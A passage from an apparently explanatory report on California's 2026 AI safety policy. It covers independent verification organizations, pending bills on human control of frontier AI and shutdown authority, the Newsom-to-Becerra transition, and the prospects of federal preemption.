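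Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation, but his statement doesn't commit the company to any of the recommendations. Until recently Cuéllar worked at the Carnegie Endowment, where he co-wrote its advice on SB 53. Dean Ball, who advised on the same report, has since joined OpenAI. Such moves are common in a small field, but they mean that the state, the developers and the supposedly outside experts often draw on the same few dozen people.

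In that advice, Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma that applies to the whole plan. Regulating too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They recommend building up evidence and the capacity to verify it, so that later laws have stronger evidence behind them. They also warn that early choices, such as which companies the rules cover and how officials sort incident reports, will shape California's approach for years.

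GovOps faces this problem with the IVO criteria, which it has to finish by 1 May for a voluntary scheme while legislators are debating a mandatory one. A 12-person lab that tests medical chatbots could be an excellent voluntary IVO but be unable to keep a permanent team inside Halden. Legislators may later have to replace criteria that suit Larkfield, but Larkfield may never qualify if GovOps writes them for auditing frontier labs. GovOps could sensibly avoid this by creating separate categories of designation, which would also make it easier for legislators to reserve compulsory work for the best-equipped IVOs.

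### The Legislature and the new governor

Newsom wanted the recommendations to pass before he left office. In late November he said he was "ready to go" with a special session on AI but needed legislative leaders to agree, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). On 1 December he said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for laws that had not yet passed. By then Becerra was more likely than Newsom to call any special session, according to Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026).

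Wolffe also wrote that a special session would let the laws take effect immediately. Under California's constitution, a law from a special session normally takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends. Legislators can make a bill effective at once with a two-thirds vote in either a special or a regular session. The advantage of a special session is that a committee can take up a bill without the usual 30-day wait.

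The regular session opened on 7 December with several AI bills, The San Francisco Focal reported. Sen. Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act with Bonta's support. The bill would require developers of frontier models to publish monthly reports on how they use their computing power. If AI development was speeding up in a way that threatened security or the developers' control, the Office of Emergency Services could limit the use of AI in AI research, delay the internal use of new models, or make developers spend a share of their computing power on reducing risks.

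One bill by McNerney would temporarily pause work on recursive self-improvement. Another of his measures would require outside evaluators set up under an earlier law, presumably SB 813's independent verification organizations, to oversee AI development continuously. The second measure is the most direct route from the voluntary scheme to a mandatory one. If it passes as an ordinary bill in 2027, it would take effect on 1 January 2028, the same day as Illinois's audit requirement.

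Becerra's position has become firmer. In September, on the day of Newsom's order, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, had committed to firm policies on AI safety. In November, as governor-elect, Becerra said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". He called the recommendations "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to put standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority into law.

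That promise is clear enough that a law requiring some outside check of the largest developers will probably pass in 2027, though it could be much weaker than GovOps recommends. Legislators removed audits from SB 53 in 2025 and safety standards from SB 813 in 2026. "Independent verification" could mean a team of evaluators with access to Halden's internal tests, or one short report a year from a firm that Halden chose.

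Becerra could also change the scheme through the budget, without changing either law. He must propose his first budget by 10 January, less than a week after he takes office. If the budget doesn't fund enough GovOps staff to review applications, the state could publish all its criteria on time and still designate almost no applicants.

### Could the federal government stop it?

Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption. In 2025 it considered a moratorium on state AI rules as part of President Trump's spending package, as GovTech reported, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicted with federal law or the Constitution.

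SB 813 and AB 1405 would be fairly hard to challenge in such a lawsuit. SB 813 doesn't require AI companies to do anything, and states have regulated professions such as accounting for more than a century. The weakest point is probably AB 1405's registration rule for auditors based outside California, who could argue that it burdens interstate commerce. A federal ban on state laws "regulating AI" might not cover either statute, depending on its wording.

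The November recommendations would be much easier to challenge in court. If California ordered Halden to shut down a model, customers in all 50 states could lose it. Halden could argue that one state had no right to make that decision for the others, and a judge might well want to hear that argument before letting a shutdown continue for long. Developers could also challenge a duty to publish safety information as compelled speech.

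So far the Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a critical commentary, says that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and that no public authority receives the reports. A moral commitment cannot override a state law, but companies may argue that it makes one unnecessary. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) notes that in October a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, told Emil Michael to set up a system for reporting AI incidents. If Congress made that system compulsory, developers would have a stronger case that California's reports were redundant.

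A federal law could also copy California's approach. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies and points out that the Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories. Those staff work for the government, while IVOs would be private, so the comparison supports permanent access more than private auditing.

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for mandatory vetting of frontier models by either IVOs or the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The six fuller audits assumed earlier would use almost half of the center's $15 million budget, which Third Way considers too small for systematic assessments. The small budget makes private IVOs attractive to Congress, and California would by then have the most experience in choosing them.

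A federal law's effect on state audits would depend on whether it set a minimum or a maximum. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". If Congress required at least one audit every two years, Illinois could keep its yearly audit and California could add permanent evaluators. If that were the maximum instead, Halden could skip the Illinois audit in alternate years, and McNerney's continuous oversight would be void even if Becerra had already signed it.
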